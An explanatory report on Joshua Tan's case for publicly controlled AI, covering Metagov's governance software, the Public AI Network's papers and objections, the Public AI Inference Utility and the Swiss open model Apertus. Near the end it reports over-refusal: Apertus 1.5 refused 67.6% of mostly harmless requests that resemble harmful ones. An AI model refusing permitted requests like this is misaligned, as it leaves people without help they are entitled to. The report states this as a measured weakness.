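# Joshua Tan's case for public AI infrastructure under democratic control

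## Joshua Tan, Metagov and self-government in online communities

Joshua Tan is a mathematician and computer scientist who argues that AI models and the computing power that runs them should be public infrastructure that is open to everyone, accountable to the public and maintained as a lasting public good. He and his collaborators call this public AI. They have built the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that lets anyone use models made by public institutions.

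A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns a request into a reply. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the first and costlier stage, the model learns from a mass of data. In post-training, developers make it useful and shape its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Compute means the chips and data centres that training and inference need. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. An open source model also comes with its code and training data, so outsiders can examine how it was made. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is open source in this sense. In EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Martin Jaggi, one of its leaders,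 describes its data, training pipeline and methodology as open.

### Career and present posts

Tan came to AI policy from the question of how people in an online group can govern themselves when one of them controls the software. He first studied art history, as he mentions in Stanford PACS's *Joshua Tan*, and took degrees at Yale and New York University before starting a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. His entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, lists Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke as his supervisors.

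His main tools are category theory and sheaf theory. Category theory studies mathematical objects through the relations between them, which makes it suited to building complicated systems out of simpler ones. Sheaf theory studies whether and how local pieces of information fit together into a consistent whole. In his thesis, Tan tried applying both to the theory of machine learning. He has since applied them to organizations of people, according to *Joshua Tan*, a profile by Harvard's Ash Center, where he is a policy fellow for 2026–27. He stayed at Oxford for a postdoc, has held fellowships at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and has taught at Harvard's law school and Carnegie Mellon's policy school.

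He is also chief technology officer of Current AI. The Ash Center calls the post interim, but the undated *Josh Tan* from the Berkman Klein Center, also at Harvard, does not, so it is unclear whether the appointment has become permanent. Current AI is a nonprofit that started at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Its total commitments now exceed $400 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, and its aim is a "public option" for AI, a public service that competes with private ones. Its experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, runs on Apertus. Tan also leads product and strategy for what both Harvard centres call the movement for public AI, and he runs Stanford AO, an incubator and laboratory for autonomous organizations.

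Tan's current role at Metagov, the research collective he co-founded, is unclear. The Ash Center describes his role there as past in one sentence but calls him Metagov's research director in another. Tan was Metagov's founding executive director, and was succeeded by Eugene Leventhal in 2023 and Liz Barry in 2024. In January 2025, Metagov's *People* directory listed Tan under the board and other people as research directors. The Berkman Klein Center also describes his role at Metagov in the past tense, so he has probably stopped directing its work, though he may still sit on the board.

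### Metagov and its projects

Metagov grew out of "Governing Virtual Worlds", a 2019 seminar at Harvard Law School that Lawrence Lessig taught with Tan as his teaching assistant. Tan and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, developed the idea and took it to Lessig, to Primavera De Filippi, who had also lectured on the course, and to Joi Ito, Kang's mentor. They had in mind a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, but in January 2020 Metagov became an independent nonprofit, with Tan, Kang, De Filippi and Lessig as its first board.

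Metagov is short for metagovernance. In their original statement, which Metagov still publishes, the founders start from the observation that people online can govern themselves only as far as a platform's architecture allows. Metagovernance covers both how that architecture enables and limits the institutions users can create and how it regulates dealings between those institutions. The collective set out to study metagovernance and to build software that would expand what users could do. At one point, Metagov counted nearly 900 members and 13 research directors.

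Some of Metagov's projects are research infrastructure, such as Govbase, an open database of projects and tools in online governance. The Metagov Gateway, a more ambitious project, connects tools for making decisions to the platforms where those decisions take effect. Without it, a community may deliberate in one program, vote in another and then depend on an administrator to carry out the result somewhere else. Metagov, then called the Metagovernance Project, listed the chat services Discord and Slack, the code host GitHub and the decision-making tool Loomio among the services the Gateway supports.

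Tan founded DAOstar in May 2021, according to The Org's *Joshua Tan*. It is a standards body for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that keep their rules, and often their money, in programs on a blockchain. DAOstar brings these groups together to agree on a common technical standard for Ethereum, the blockchain many of them use.

### The problem of the unchecked administrator

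The theory behind much of this appears in *Modular Politics* (Schneider et al., 2021), which Tan wrote with Nathan Schneider, De Filippi, Seth Frey and Amy Zhang. They point out that elections, boards and term limits are normal in any incorporated body, but the software of most online communities doesn't support them. The software gives administrators and moderators unchecked power, and groups that want another arrangement have to improvise.

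In *Introducing Modpol, a Game Mod for Governance* (2022), Schneider's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder later explained the point using the example of a picnic. Friends in a park decide where to lay the blanket, and when to leave because of the weather, by listening to one another and reading gestures. They then go home and continue talking in a chat group. Only the friend who happened to set up the group can censor the others, remove them and change the settings. Even if she never abuses this power, her friends may grow more careful about disagreeing with her. The laboratory calls this pattern "implicit feudalism".

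The way most online communities are governed has a technical origin. The first communities needed somebody with the skill to own and run a server, and their software borrowed the idea of roles and permissions from the UNIX operating system. In *PolicyKit*, Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein (2020) describe how nearly every major community platform still works on this model. There are exceptions. The members of LambdaMOO, an early virtual world, moved from rule by its "wizards" to petitions and votes, and English Wikipedia makes major decisions by open deliberation. But people carry out most of these procedures by hand, and those who do the work burn out.

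### Ostrom's framework

Schneider and colleagues drew on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Nobel laureate who studied communities that manage shared resources. With her husband Vincent and others at Indiana University, she developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, which begins with the participants and the choices they face. Theories of government since Plato have instead tended to sort whole regimes into types, such as monarchy, oligarchy and democracy, which is little help to a chat group that wants to fix one problem.

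Its basic unit is the action situation, a game-like setting in which people make individual choices and collective decisions under a set of rules. A village meeting that allots irrigation water would be an action situation, and so would the election of its chair. Larger institutions consist of many such situations, linked or nested inside one another. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a city's storm water drainage, which may depend on four levels of government, planning and parks departments, courts and citizens. The Ostroms called this arrangement of overlapping decision-making centres polycentric.

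Ostrom also distinguished everyday decisions from constitutional choice, her term for decisions about how a group makes its rules. She found that in successful communities, the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. She stressed that a self-governing group has to be clear about who belongs to it and what it governs.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge criticisms of the framework. IAD treats people as individuals who choose rationally, which may leave it poorly equipped to deal with history, or with how people come to have their interests and identities. Its users had also never specified exactly how one action situation may connect to another. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), by Frey, Jules Hedges, Tan and Philipp Zahn, addresses this gap by using category theory to treat situations as games that a designer can join together. The designer can nest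 one game inside another, let players choose which game to enter, or make an early result matter much later, and can still analyse the whole with the standard methods of game theory. *Modular Politics* uses the same picture of linked games, without this kind of mathematics, to work out what software for it would look like.

### How Modular Politics fits together

"Modular Politics" proposes a "governance layer" for online networks with four properties. It should be modular, so that communities can assemble their systems from parts, and expressive, so that it can carry out as wide a range of procedures as possible. It should also be portable, so that a tool written for one platform works on another, and interoperable, so that groups on different platforms can exchange data and influence each other's decisions. These goals conflict a little, because parts that fit together need standard connections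 and, according to the paper, standardization may reduce expressiveness somewhat.

To show how the parts work, they invent a multiplayer game in which teams, called guilds, compete to build monuments. The game's software is the Platform. An installation of Modular Politics on it is an Instance, which sets which players and objects the system covers and what it may do to them. Governance within an Instance takes place in Orgs. Each guild is an Org, and its officers can form a smaller Org inside it, whose members remain subject to the guild's rules.

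An Org acts through Modules, pieces of software that each carry out a procedure such as an election or a petition. A Module's settings are called Policies. A Module for electing a guild leader has one Policy for the term length and another for the share of support a candidate needs. One Module's output can be another's input, even across servers. For example, two guilds could make a contract under which a Module automatically pays compensation if either side breaks it. Anyone who can see and use a Module can also read its code.

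A Monitor is a Module that can only observe and report, for example on how fast each guild is building. Other Modules can then act on the report. In one of the paper's examples, a guild that falls behind its rivals automatically loses its rest breaks.

Permissions determine who may create an Org, run a Module or query data. They pass downwards, so a restriction on an Instance applies to every Org within it. All permissions ultimately derive from the operator of the Platform.

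### The sculpture group

The paper's clearest hypothetical example is a social-media group where several thousand people discuss sculpture. Its founders have set it up so that any member can propose a change to how the group runs, and a majority of active members can pass it.

Some members begin posting pictures of sculptures that others find obscene. Members propose rules banning certain content, and several pass. The founders, who are moderators by default, start deleting posts under the new rules, but members soon complain that the deletions are sloppy and unexplained. The group therefore has legitimate rules but no trusted way to apply them. A member proposes juries, and that proposal also passes.

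From then on, when someone flags a post, it disappears and the platform picks a jury of five at random from members who have volunteered. Jurors who favour removal have to name the rule that the post breaks. If nobody objects, the removal becomes permanent; otherwise the post returns. In the model's terms, the jury is a Module, and the number five could be one of its Policies.

That rule protects posts more than it may seem to. Suppose four in five of the volunteers would remove a picture. The chance that five random jurors all agree to remove it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so the picture stays up two times in three. If nine in ten would remove it, it still stays up about four times in ten. Jurors would remove pictures often only if the volunteers were nearly unanimous. That could happen, since people who dislike the pictures have the most reason to volunteer, and drawing jurors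 at random from the volunteers doesn't correct for that.

In the story, some members come to think that the juries censor too much. They cannot find a majority to abolish the juries, but they win a vote for a bot, called a Monitor, that publishes how many posts members have flagged and how the juries voted. Members learn from the figures which rules confuse jurors. The group uses this evidence to rewrite those rules, and removals fall.

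In the paper's other, less tidy case, the founder of a software project, tired of being its "benevolent dictator", sets up an elected legislature, an executive and a body to oversee them. Formal power changes hands in a day, but nobody listens to the new officials because developers still defer to her. Her informal power takes much longer to weaken, and does so only after developers, shamed by published participation statistics, start taking part. In the end she runs for a seat and wins it.

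### What the model leaves unsolved

Both stories are fiction, so their good endings are not evidence that the system would work. *Modular Politics* sketches a design but does not include a prototype or a test. Schneider and colleagues write that they have not shown that communities would innovate more easily with their system, or worked out which forms of government it could express. They also expect the design to have political biases of its own, which they have not yet examined. They insist that software cannot replace a culture in which members trust the process and act in good faith.

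People can also use a flexible toolkit to build an oppressive regime. The authors acknowledge this but "suspect" that flexibility will still produce more accountability overall than the tools platforms use now. Their view has some merit, because members can inspect a written procedure and propose to amend it, which is harder to do with an administrator's habits. But members have to want to do so, and a founder who benefits from the default has little reason to install anything else. In the authors' imaginary game, players with strong reputations draw others into autocratic guilds.

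The dependence on the operator is the more serious weakness. The sculpture group's members can outvote its founders, but no jury or election inside the group could stop the company that owns the social network from narrowing what the group is allowed to decide or withdrawing the system altogether. Schneider and colleagues treat the ownership and regulation of platforms as separate work that their proposal complements. Under their model, a well-governed group could therefore exist on an unaccountable platform, and its members' only remedy would be to leave.

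### What was built

Zhang, one of the five authors, had already implemented part of the idea in PolicyKit, published with Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein in 2020. The software, also based on Ostrom's framework, separates an action, such as renaming a channel, from the policy that determines whether it is allowed, such as approval by three random members. Members write policies as short Python programs, which PolicyKit enforces on Slack or Reddit. Following Ostrom's distinction, it handles changes to the rules separately from everyday actions. Every community begins with one rule, that a majority must approve any constitutional change, and a majority can vote to replace that rule too.

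Zhang and colleagues used PolicyKit to build a random jury, a multistage caucus, a reputation system and a version of Wikipedia's procedure for choosing administrators. *Modular Politics* had left open whether software could express such procedures, and these examples are decent evidence that it can. They do not show whether communities that adopt the procedures are better governed. The operator keeps its power here too, because an existing administrator must grant PolicyKit an administrator's powers to install it. Metagov later included PolicyKit with its Gateway.

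Modpol, which followed, is a direct implementation of *Modular Politics* in Minetest, an open source building game that resembles Minecraft. Schneider leads the project, and Tan is not among its credited contributors. The game was a good setting for a test because Frey had found in a large study of Minecraft servers that autocracy was the norm there. Modpol reverses the usual defaults. It gives powers to groups rather than individuals, new groups inherit the rules of the group they form within, and decisions need the consent of all members unless the group chooses otherwise. Players can still choose to set up an autocracy.

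In January 2022 Modpol's developers described it as very much a work in progress, and they gave no results from play. The code also leaves much of the control with whoever runs the server. According to the project's documentation, MEDLab's *Modpol for Minetest*, administrators can delete a module from the program's files, which removes it for every player, and can reset all the groups at once with a command meant for testing.

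Metagov has since moved some of its attention to AI. By May 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide directory listed the Public AI Inference Utility among the collective's projects, along with PolicyKit and Govbase.

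## Why Tan wants AI built as public infrastructure

*Modular Politics*, which Tan co-wrote, sets aside the question of who owns a platform. His work on public AI starts with that question because he and his collaborators expect AI to become a service that nearly everyone relies on.

### The Public AI Network

Tan has made most of this case through the Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers, policy people and builders. The coalition dates from 2023, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Public AI Network* (2024). It aims to make public capacity part of the AI policy debate, coordinate research, and help governments and technical teams build public AI.

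Tan and SJ Klein of the Berkman Klein Center opened the Network's research seminar in January 2024. The schedule of the *Public AI Seminar* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier as the first guest, with a talk on a public option for AI, followed by Lawrence Lessig the next month. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio later spoke on a network of publicly funded AI laboratories. Other speakers were building public models, including Leslie Teo of SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and Magnus Sahlgren of GPT-SW3, a Swedish model. Tan has organized the seminar with partners including B Cavello of the Aspen Institute and Alek Krasodomski of the think tank Chatham House.

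The Network released its white paper for "Towards a More Public AI", an event at the Library of Congress in August 2024. In his keynote there, Lessig compared corporations to AIs whose built-in objective is to make money, and called for massive funding of other approaches before the industry settled on a business model. On 11 February 2025, during the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the Network held a "Public AI Congress", and the conference programme lists Tan as a speaker. The wider membership first met that September in an online call. Aspen Digital's *Public AI Community Call* (2025) records that Tan presented the Inference Utility on the call.

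### Two papers called "Public AI"

In its white paper, the Public AI Network (2024) credits the phrase "public AI" to Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote *Build AI by the People, for the People* for *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. They argued that a publicly funded language model could serve as an open platform for small businesses, nonprofits and individual entrepreneurs. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on Schneier's website, adds that such a model would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice for companies to match.

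Two papers from 2024 are titled *Public AI* and are easy to confuse. The Network published *Infrastructure for the Common Good* in August. Tan is one of its eight collaborators, with Klein, Cavello, Krasodomski, Brandon Jackson, Nick Garcia, Flynn Devine and Eleanor Tursman. Mozilla published *Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone* at the end of September. The AI Now Institute correctly credits that paper to Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman; Tan is not one of its authors. In its own paper, the Network thanks Marda and Sun for their help and mentions Mozilla's forthcoming report.

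The Mozilla Foundation and the Network have overlapping definitions of public AI. Mozilla's *Public AI* describes an "ecosystem of initiatives" that promote public goods, public orientation and public use at every step of AI development. In practice this means shared resources, attention to people whom the market serves badly, and applications in the public interest. The Network instead sets conditions that a system must meet, including ultimate public control. For example, Mozilla's definition covers a nonprofit's tool for spotting illegal mines, but the Network would also ask who controls the tool and who will pay for it in ten years.

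In another white paper titled *Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) compare Mozilla's approach with the Network's and find a further difference. Mozilla wants an ecosystem that neither companies nor governments can steer alone, while the Network gives the state a leading role. Sieker and colleagues also fault Mozilla for proposing no concrete way to reduce the existing dependence on large firms. They are not entirely independent, since Tarkowski commented on the Network's paper and Jackson reviewed theirs.

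### What the white paper asks for

The Network's definition has three features, including public access and public accountability. Public access means that everyone can use essential AI capabilities for free or at cost. Publishing code isn't enough, because language, location and money also keep people out. Public accountability means that a system's builders put public benefit first and the public has ultimate control.

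The last feature, permanent public goods, concerns what happens after launch. The collaborators cite Twitter and Reddit, whose users spent years building what looked like a commons before the owners began to enclose it. To prevent this, a public AI system needs lasting funding and some protection against private capture. State ownership traditionally provided both. The collaborators also consider usage fees, philanthropy and companies controlled by representative deliberative bodies rather than shareholders.

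A system must have all three features to qualify as public AI. A free commercial chatbot offers access but not public control, and an open source model isn't permanent if its makers run out of money. One reason the collaborators gave for requiring all three was that they expected companies to call their own products "public AI".

The white paper understates the conflict between access and permanence. A service that charges only its running costs earns nothing towards training its next model. The collaborators hope some public services will earn enough to sustain and improve themselves, but then the "cost" users pay has to include developing future models, or a government has to fund that development.

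The white paper also sorts projects into three types. Horizontal platforms each supply one ingredient of AI, such as data or compute. One example is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing power, datasets and models. Vertical platforms are complete services for the public, like the BBC or the US Postal Service. The collaborators knew of none in AI in 2024; the Inference Utility came later. New public goods meet needs that markets neglect. The white paper's examples include AuroraGPT, a model for scientists under development at Argonne National Laboratory, and "Doctor AI", a free medical service that nobody had yet built.

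Tan and his collaborators think that large AI models tend towards natural monopoly, because compute, data and specialists are expensive and because feedback from users helps the biggest services improve fastest. They see today's low prices as a way to draw customers in. They expect companies to raise prices or let quality slip once customers find it hard to leave, much as Apple came to take up to 30% of sales through its App Store.

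Glenn Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, disputes a similar forecast in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He was responding to a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, rather than to Tan. He asks why so many people in the industry work more than 60 hours a week if there is so little competition. He is right about the present, since several rich companies are still competing for this market. The Network's evidence for its forecast consists mostly of analogies with older platforms. The analogies are reasonable, but a government that spent billions because of them would be betting that AI will develop the same way.

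### Why free weights are not enough

Tan's other main argument depends less on that bet. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a short position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that open source cannot do for AI what it did for software. Tan wrote it with Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University, Katherine Elkins of Kenyon College and Sahlgren, now at AI Sweden.

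Part of the argument comes from Sahlgren's seminar talk, which the Network drew on in its white paper. If a public institution trains a model but has no public compute to run it on, it can reach users only by giving the weights away. Hosting companies then earn money from the model, while the institution still has to look for grants.

Tan and colleagues argue more generally that open source software spread because most of it ran on ordinary computers, so anyone with a copy could use it. But a large model's weights are useless unless somebody supplies the processors to run the model and the engineers to keep it running. Turning the weights into a useful assistant also takes post-training, connections to other tools and regular updates, which companies often keep private even when they publish the weights. Funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for inference.

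Developers of open models also have a harder time learning from user feedback. A company that runs its own chatbot sees what users ask and which answers they like, and can use this to improve the next version. When dozens of hosts run an open model, that information is scattered among them. Meanwhile, the makers of closed models can freely use the datasets, tests and techniques that open source contributors publish.

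The economic part of the argument uses the idea of a pure public good, which nobody can be shut out of and which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Openly licensed weights come close to this. Tan and colleagues compare them to a library whose books are all free to read and copy, and whose catalogue grows until ordinary readers can't find anything without hiring a private guide. The books remain public goods, but only people who pay the guide can reach their contents. Economists call such a good an impure public good. Tan and colleagues conclude that publishing weights will not give everyone access to AI unless public institutions also fund and run the missing parts.

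The example is good, but it does not fully support that conclusion. Many public goods depend on private ones. Roads are of little use without vehicles, yet few people think the state should make cars. Inference is also more like a car than a library book, because a processor that is busy with one person's request has less capacity for another's. Markets often supply such goods well. The case for public inference therefore has to rest on something else, such as users too poor to pay, languages that companies neglect, or hosts that may not last. Tan and colleagues mention all of these problems but don't measure them.

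Tan and his co-authors propose four principles. Public money and infrastructure should support post-training, deployment, inference and the collection of feedback as well as pre-training. Everyone, including local communities and researchers in poorer countries, should be able to use and build on competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public, which may be governments, universities or nonprofits, should host and maintain the models. Private companies should make commitments on openness, safety and community control, whether voluntarily or because they are required to.

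Tan and colleagues list four ways countries already pursue public AI: contracting private laboratories, joint projects of universities and civic groups, close state control of companies, and direct public provision. Their examples of state control are China's AI programmes and parts of the United Arab Emirates' strategy. It is hard to see how either would meet the white paper's demand that the public have ultimate control. Counting them as public AI would extend the term to any government-backed AI, but excluding them would mean there is much less public AI in the world than the list suggests.

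### Five objections

Tan and colleagues reply to five opposing views, each in about a paragraph. One is that the market is doing well enough because companies offer strong models cheaply or for free. They reply that "access is not governance", as users cannot inspect these systems and a company can withdraw one at any time. This is true, but it shows only that people need an alternative they can depend on, which could also be an open model run on their own machine. GPT-SW3 is a more telling example. According to the paper, its makers first trained it because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages, a weakness that a company with a world market may have little reason to fix. The paper does not address whether commercial models have since become good at these languages.

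In the same reply, Tan and colleagues say that Meta and other companies with open models would gain if the public paid for inference. They seem to mean this to reassure industry. It also means taxpayers might subsidize some of the firms whose power public AI is supposed to balance.

Tan and colleagues argue against waiting for open source to catch up, as optimists about it would prefer, because well-funded companies pre-trained all of the strongest and most popular open models. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 2-7B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000. Sieker and colleagues note that even OLMo relied on a company, because the institute trained it on Google's machines.

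Those download figures are now out of date, and they were always a rough measure, because a host can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Pythia had about thirty times as many downloads as OLMo 2, though it was older, so downloads do not simply track quality. The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the best closed ones by some months, so the optimists were right that open models would stay within reach. The public sector also has its own open source model, Apertus. But companies still do most of the expensive training, and any of them could stop releasing weights, so this reply still holds fairly well.

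Tan and colleagues have a weaker reply to the next objection, that public spending and new institutions are unnecessary because companies already host open models at affordable prices. They say that such hosting may not last and that its terms can change. Their evidence is the licence for Meta's Llama models, which Meta can revoke, and the risk that Meta will stop publishing new ones. Both are problems with the supply of models, and a public host would face them too. If one company stops hosting a freely licensed model, another can take it up, and copies spread fast. Sieker and colleagues report that within a week of the release of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, people had shared more than 500 versions derived from it. Tan and colleagues also cite BLOOM, a model that researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, but this is a precedent for public training rather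 than public hosting.

They partly agree with their opponents about regulation. They argue that rules can curb harmful behaviour but do little to guarantee that people can get and use AI. The Public AI Network had made the same point by saying that regulation lets a society brake but not steer. It added that companies sometimes leave a market rather than comply, as when Meta withheld a model from the European Union.

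This underrates what regulation can do. Governments have long required telephone companies to serve remote places, and the Network's own white paper cites the American universal service rules as a model for public access. The Vanderbilt paper combines a public option with rules that would make AI infrastructure companies serve all customers on equal terms. Such rules can widen access to an existing service. The argument for public investment is stronger where no company wants to offer a service, because regulation cannot easily bring one about.

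The last objection is that public projects are slow, wasteful, unattractive to talented people and easy for special interests to capture. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern, but point to the success of GPS, the internet, the Hubble Space Telescope and the European physics laboratory CERN. They add that public AI need not mean government alone. One example they give is "Airbus for AI", a proposed joint venture between several countries.

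A list of successes does not show how often public projects succeed. Hubble is also an odd example, since it went into orbit years late with a faulty mirror. These projects are also not much like a public chatbot, which would have to compete for users against companies that release new models every few months. The funding gap suggests how hard that would be. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) reports that nonprofit laboratories had together put nearly $1 billion into open source AI, while hundreds of billions were going into private AI.

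Tan and colleagues mention the shortage of talent when they state the objection but don't address it in their reply. Lockwood presses this point hardest. The Vanderbilt paper expresses hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he answers that no such people exist in AI. He thinks governments will keep losing experts to industry until they offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. The Public AI Network makes nearly the opposite claim, that skilled technologists want to work in the public interest but cannot find the jobs. Both claims could be true of different people, and the Network gives no figures on how many would accept a public salary.

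Lockwood's other main objection, to a government building everything itself, weakens Tan's case less. He points out that the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have run national supercomputers for decades with contractors' help. Tan and colleagues accept such arrangements and count some of them as public AI.

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the whole idea of public AI in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He is responding to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a public option. He thinks a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, and he cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website. He also thinks politicians would fight over where to put the data centres, attach unrelated conditions to the project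 and influence the model itself. Its designers have to decide which sources to trust and which values to build in, and Nighohossian expects those choices to depend on who is in power.

His predictions about cost and delay matter less for a modest service that runs models other institutions have already trained than for a government laboratory that tries to match the leading companies. The worry about political influence applies to both. Spreading control across several countries or independent bodies, as Tan and colleagues suggest, might make capture harder. They end their reply by claiming that failing to offer an alternative to concentrated private power is a greater risk than capture, but they give no evidence for this.

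## How public AI would be supplied: the Inference Utility and the "Airbus for AI" proposal

Tan and his collaborators began supplying public AI on 2 September 2025, when the Public AI Inference Utility opened. It runs existing models, and its main model at launch was Apertus. A month earlier, Tan had co-written "Airbus for AI", a proposal for several countries to build and sell new AI models together. The proposal covers who would train these models and how they could compete with commercial ones.

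### The path of a request

Users type questions into a chat page that runs on Open WebUI, an open source program. Developers can instead connect their own software through an API, a standard channel for requests between programs. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes what happens next. Tan co-wrote the post, but his co-authors work for Intel or for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the post is partly an advertisement for both.

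A firewall screens the request, and an Amazon login service identifies the user. A gateway checks that the user is within a set limit, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocks prohibited topics. The request then goes to a server that holds a copy of the chosen model. A program called vLLM groups it with other people's requests, because a chip can process many at once. The server then sends the answer back to the user. The small version of Apertus runs on ordinary Intel processors and the large one on GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI work.

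Beyond Amazon's servers, the Utility spreads its traffic over donated computers in several countries, according to *About the Inference Utility* (2025), which the Utility's team published under the name Public AI. Users can choose other public models, such as Singapore's SEA-LION. The team has written national system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) for Switzerland and Singapore.

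By default, the team does not train models on what users write. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the Utility has so far done little about a problem Tan identified, which is that the makers of open models learn too little from their users. The team plans to let people contribute to AI development later if they wish.

### Who runs it and who pays

Tan is the Utility's lead maintainer. Metagov, its fiscal sponsor, handles money on the project's behalf, and Public AI lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders. Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025) lists compute donors including AWS and two smaller cloud companies, Exoscale and Cudo Compute. Public bodies also donated compute, including AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and CSCS, the Swiss national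 supercomputing centre. According to Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, an institution can offer its model through the Utility without providing compute, though the team urges it to help find donors.

Before the launch, the team worked out with AWS engineers how many GPUs it would need, according to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026). Their benchmark was the launch of Meta's Llama 3, which peaked at about 5,000 simultaneous users, and they planned for half as many. That required three groups of eight GPUs in Zurich, for which AWS gave about $124,000 in credits over three months.

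Twenty-four GPUs running for three months provide about 52,000 GPU hours, at a cost of roughly $2.40 each. If they had served all 2,500 simultaneous users, each slot would have cost about $17 a month, and many people can share a slot because no one chats all day. The actual cost is harder to determine because hosts in Austria and Germany handled a significant share of the traffic, the credits lasted far longer than planned, and the team does not report how many requests the GPUs answered.

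The usage figures are also vague. Jourdan and colleagues report "thousands" of daily active users and "thousands" of simultaneous users at peak. Both can be true only if the peaks came on unusually busy days or a large share of the day's users were online at once. The service is small by the standards of commercial chatbots.

The team wants governments and other institutions to provide stable long-term funding. For now it relies on donated GPU time and advertising, and is testing "Plus" and "Pro" tiers. It would like users to earn the extra features by contributing data, much as volunteers build Wikipedia, but may also charge subscriptions. Developers can use the service free through Hugging Face. Public AI told its newsletter readers that this free access depends on "a lot of donated compute".

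### What Apertus cost

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with CSCS. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies, even when older collections already held copies.

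Training used up to 4,096 GPUs at a time. The final run took about 6 million GPU hours, equal to all 4,096 running nonstop for two months. CSCS committed more than 10 million GPU hours in total, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, but that figure also covers research into specialized models for other fields.

The cost depends on the price of a GPU hour. At the $2.40 implied by the AWS credits, the final run would have cost about $14 million, but the GPUs in Zurich were an older type than those CSCS used, so a higher price may be fairer. At $6 to $10 an hour, the final run would have cost $36 million to $60 million, and 10 million hours would have cost $60 million to $100 million. These figures exclude salaries. CSCS owns its machines, so its actual spending was on hardware and power. Electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy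 of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

### How good it is

The first Apertus did well for a fully open model. Before post-training, the 70-billion version averaged 67.5% on six tests of general language understanding, level with Meta's Llama 3.1-70B at 67.3%. It was weaker on factual knowledge, scoring 65.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 75.9% for Llama and 83.3% for Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It led every model in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense, but scored 60.2% to Llama's 68.6% on SwitzerlandQA, a test of knowledge about Switzerland written by Apertus's developers.

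Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also take in images and audio and reason through a problem before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with newer rivals. The scores below are percentages for the finished models with reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
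| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 83.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 |

Apertus 1.5 is much better than the old version and follows instructions about as well as the other models. But Qwen, with well under half as many parameters, beats it on every test in the table, including the one about Switzerland. That weakens the argument that countries need public models because companies neglect their languages and cultures. The speech results support that argument better. Apertus 1.5 got far fewer words wrong in Polish and Ukrainian than the three open audio models in the comparison, though it still got about 44% of the Polish words wrong.

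Two other results matter for a public chatbot. The 70-billion-parameter version gave false answers to 59.6% of a set of short factual questions, up from 54.0% for its predecessor. It also refused 67.6% of a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 2.9% early in its post-training.

In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore attributes part of Apertus's performance gap to openness, since a fully open model can't use some data. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo is also fully open and is well ahead of Apertus in mathematics and programming. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about giving organizations something trustworthy to build on.

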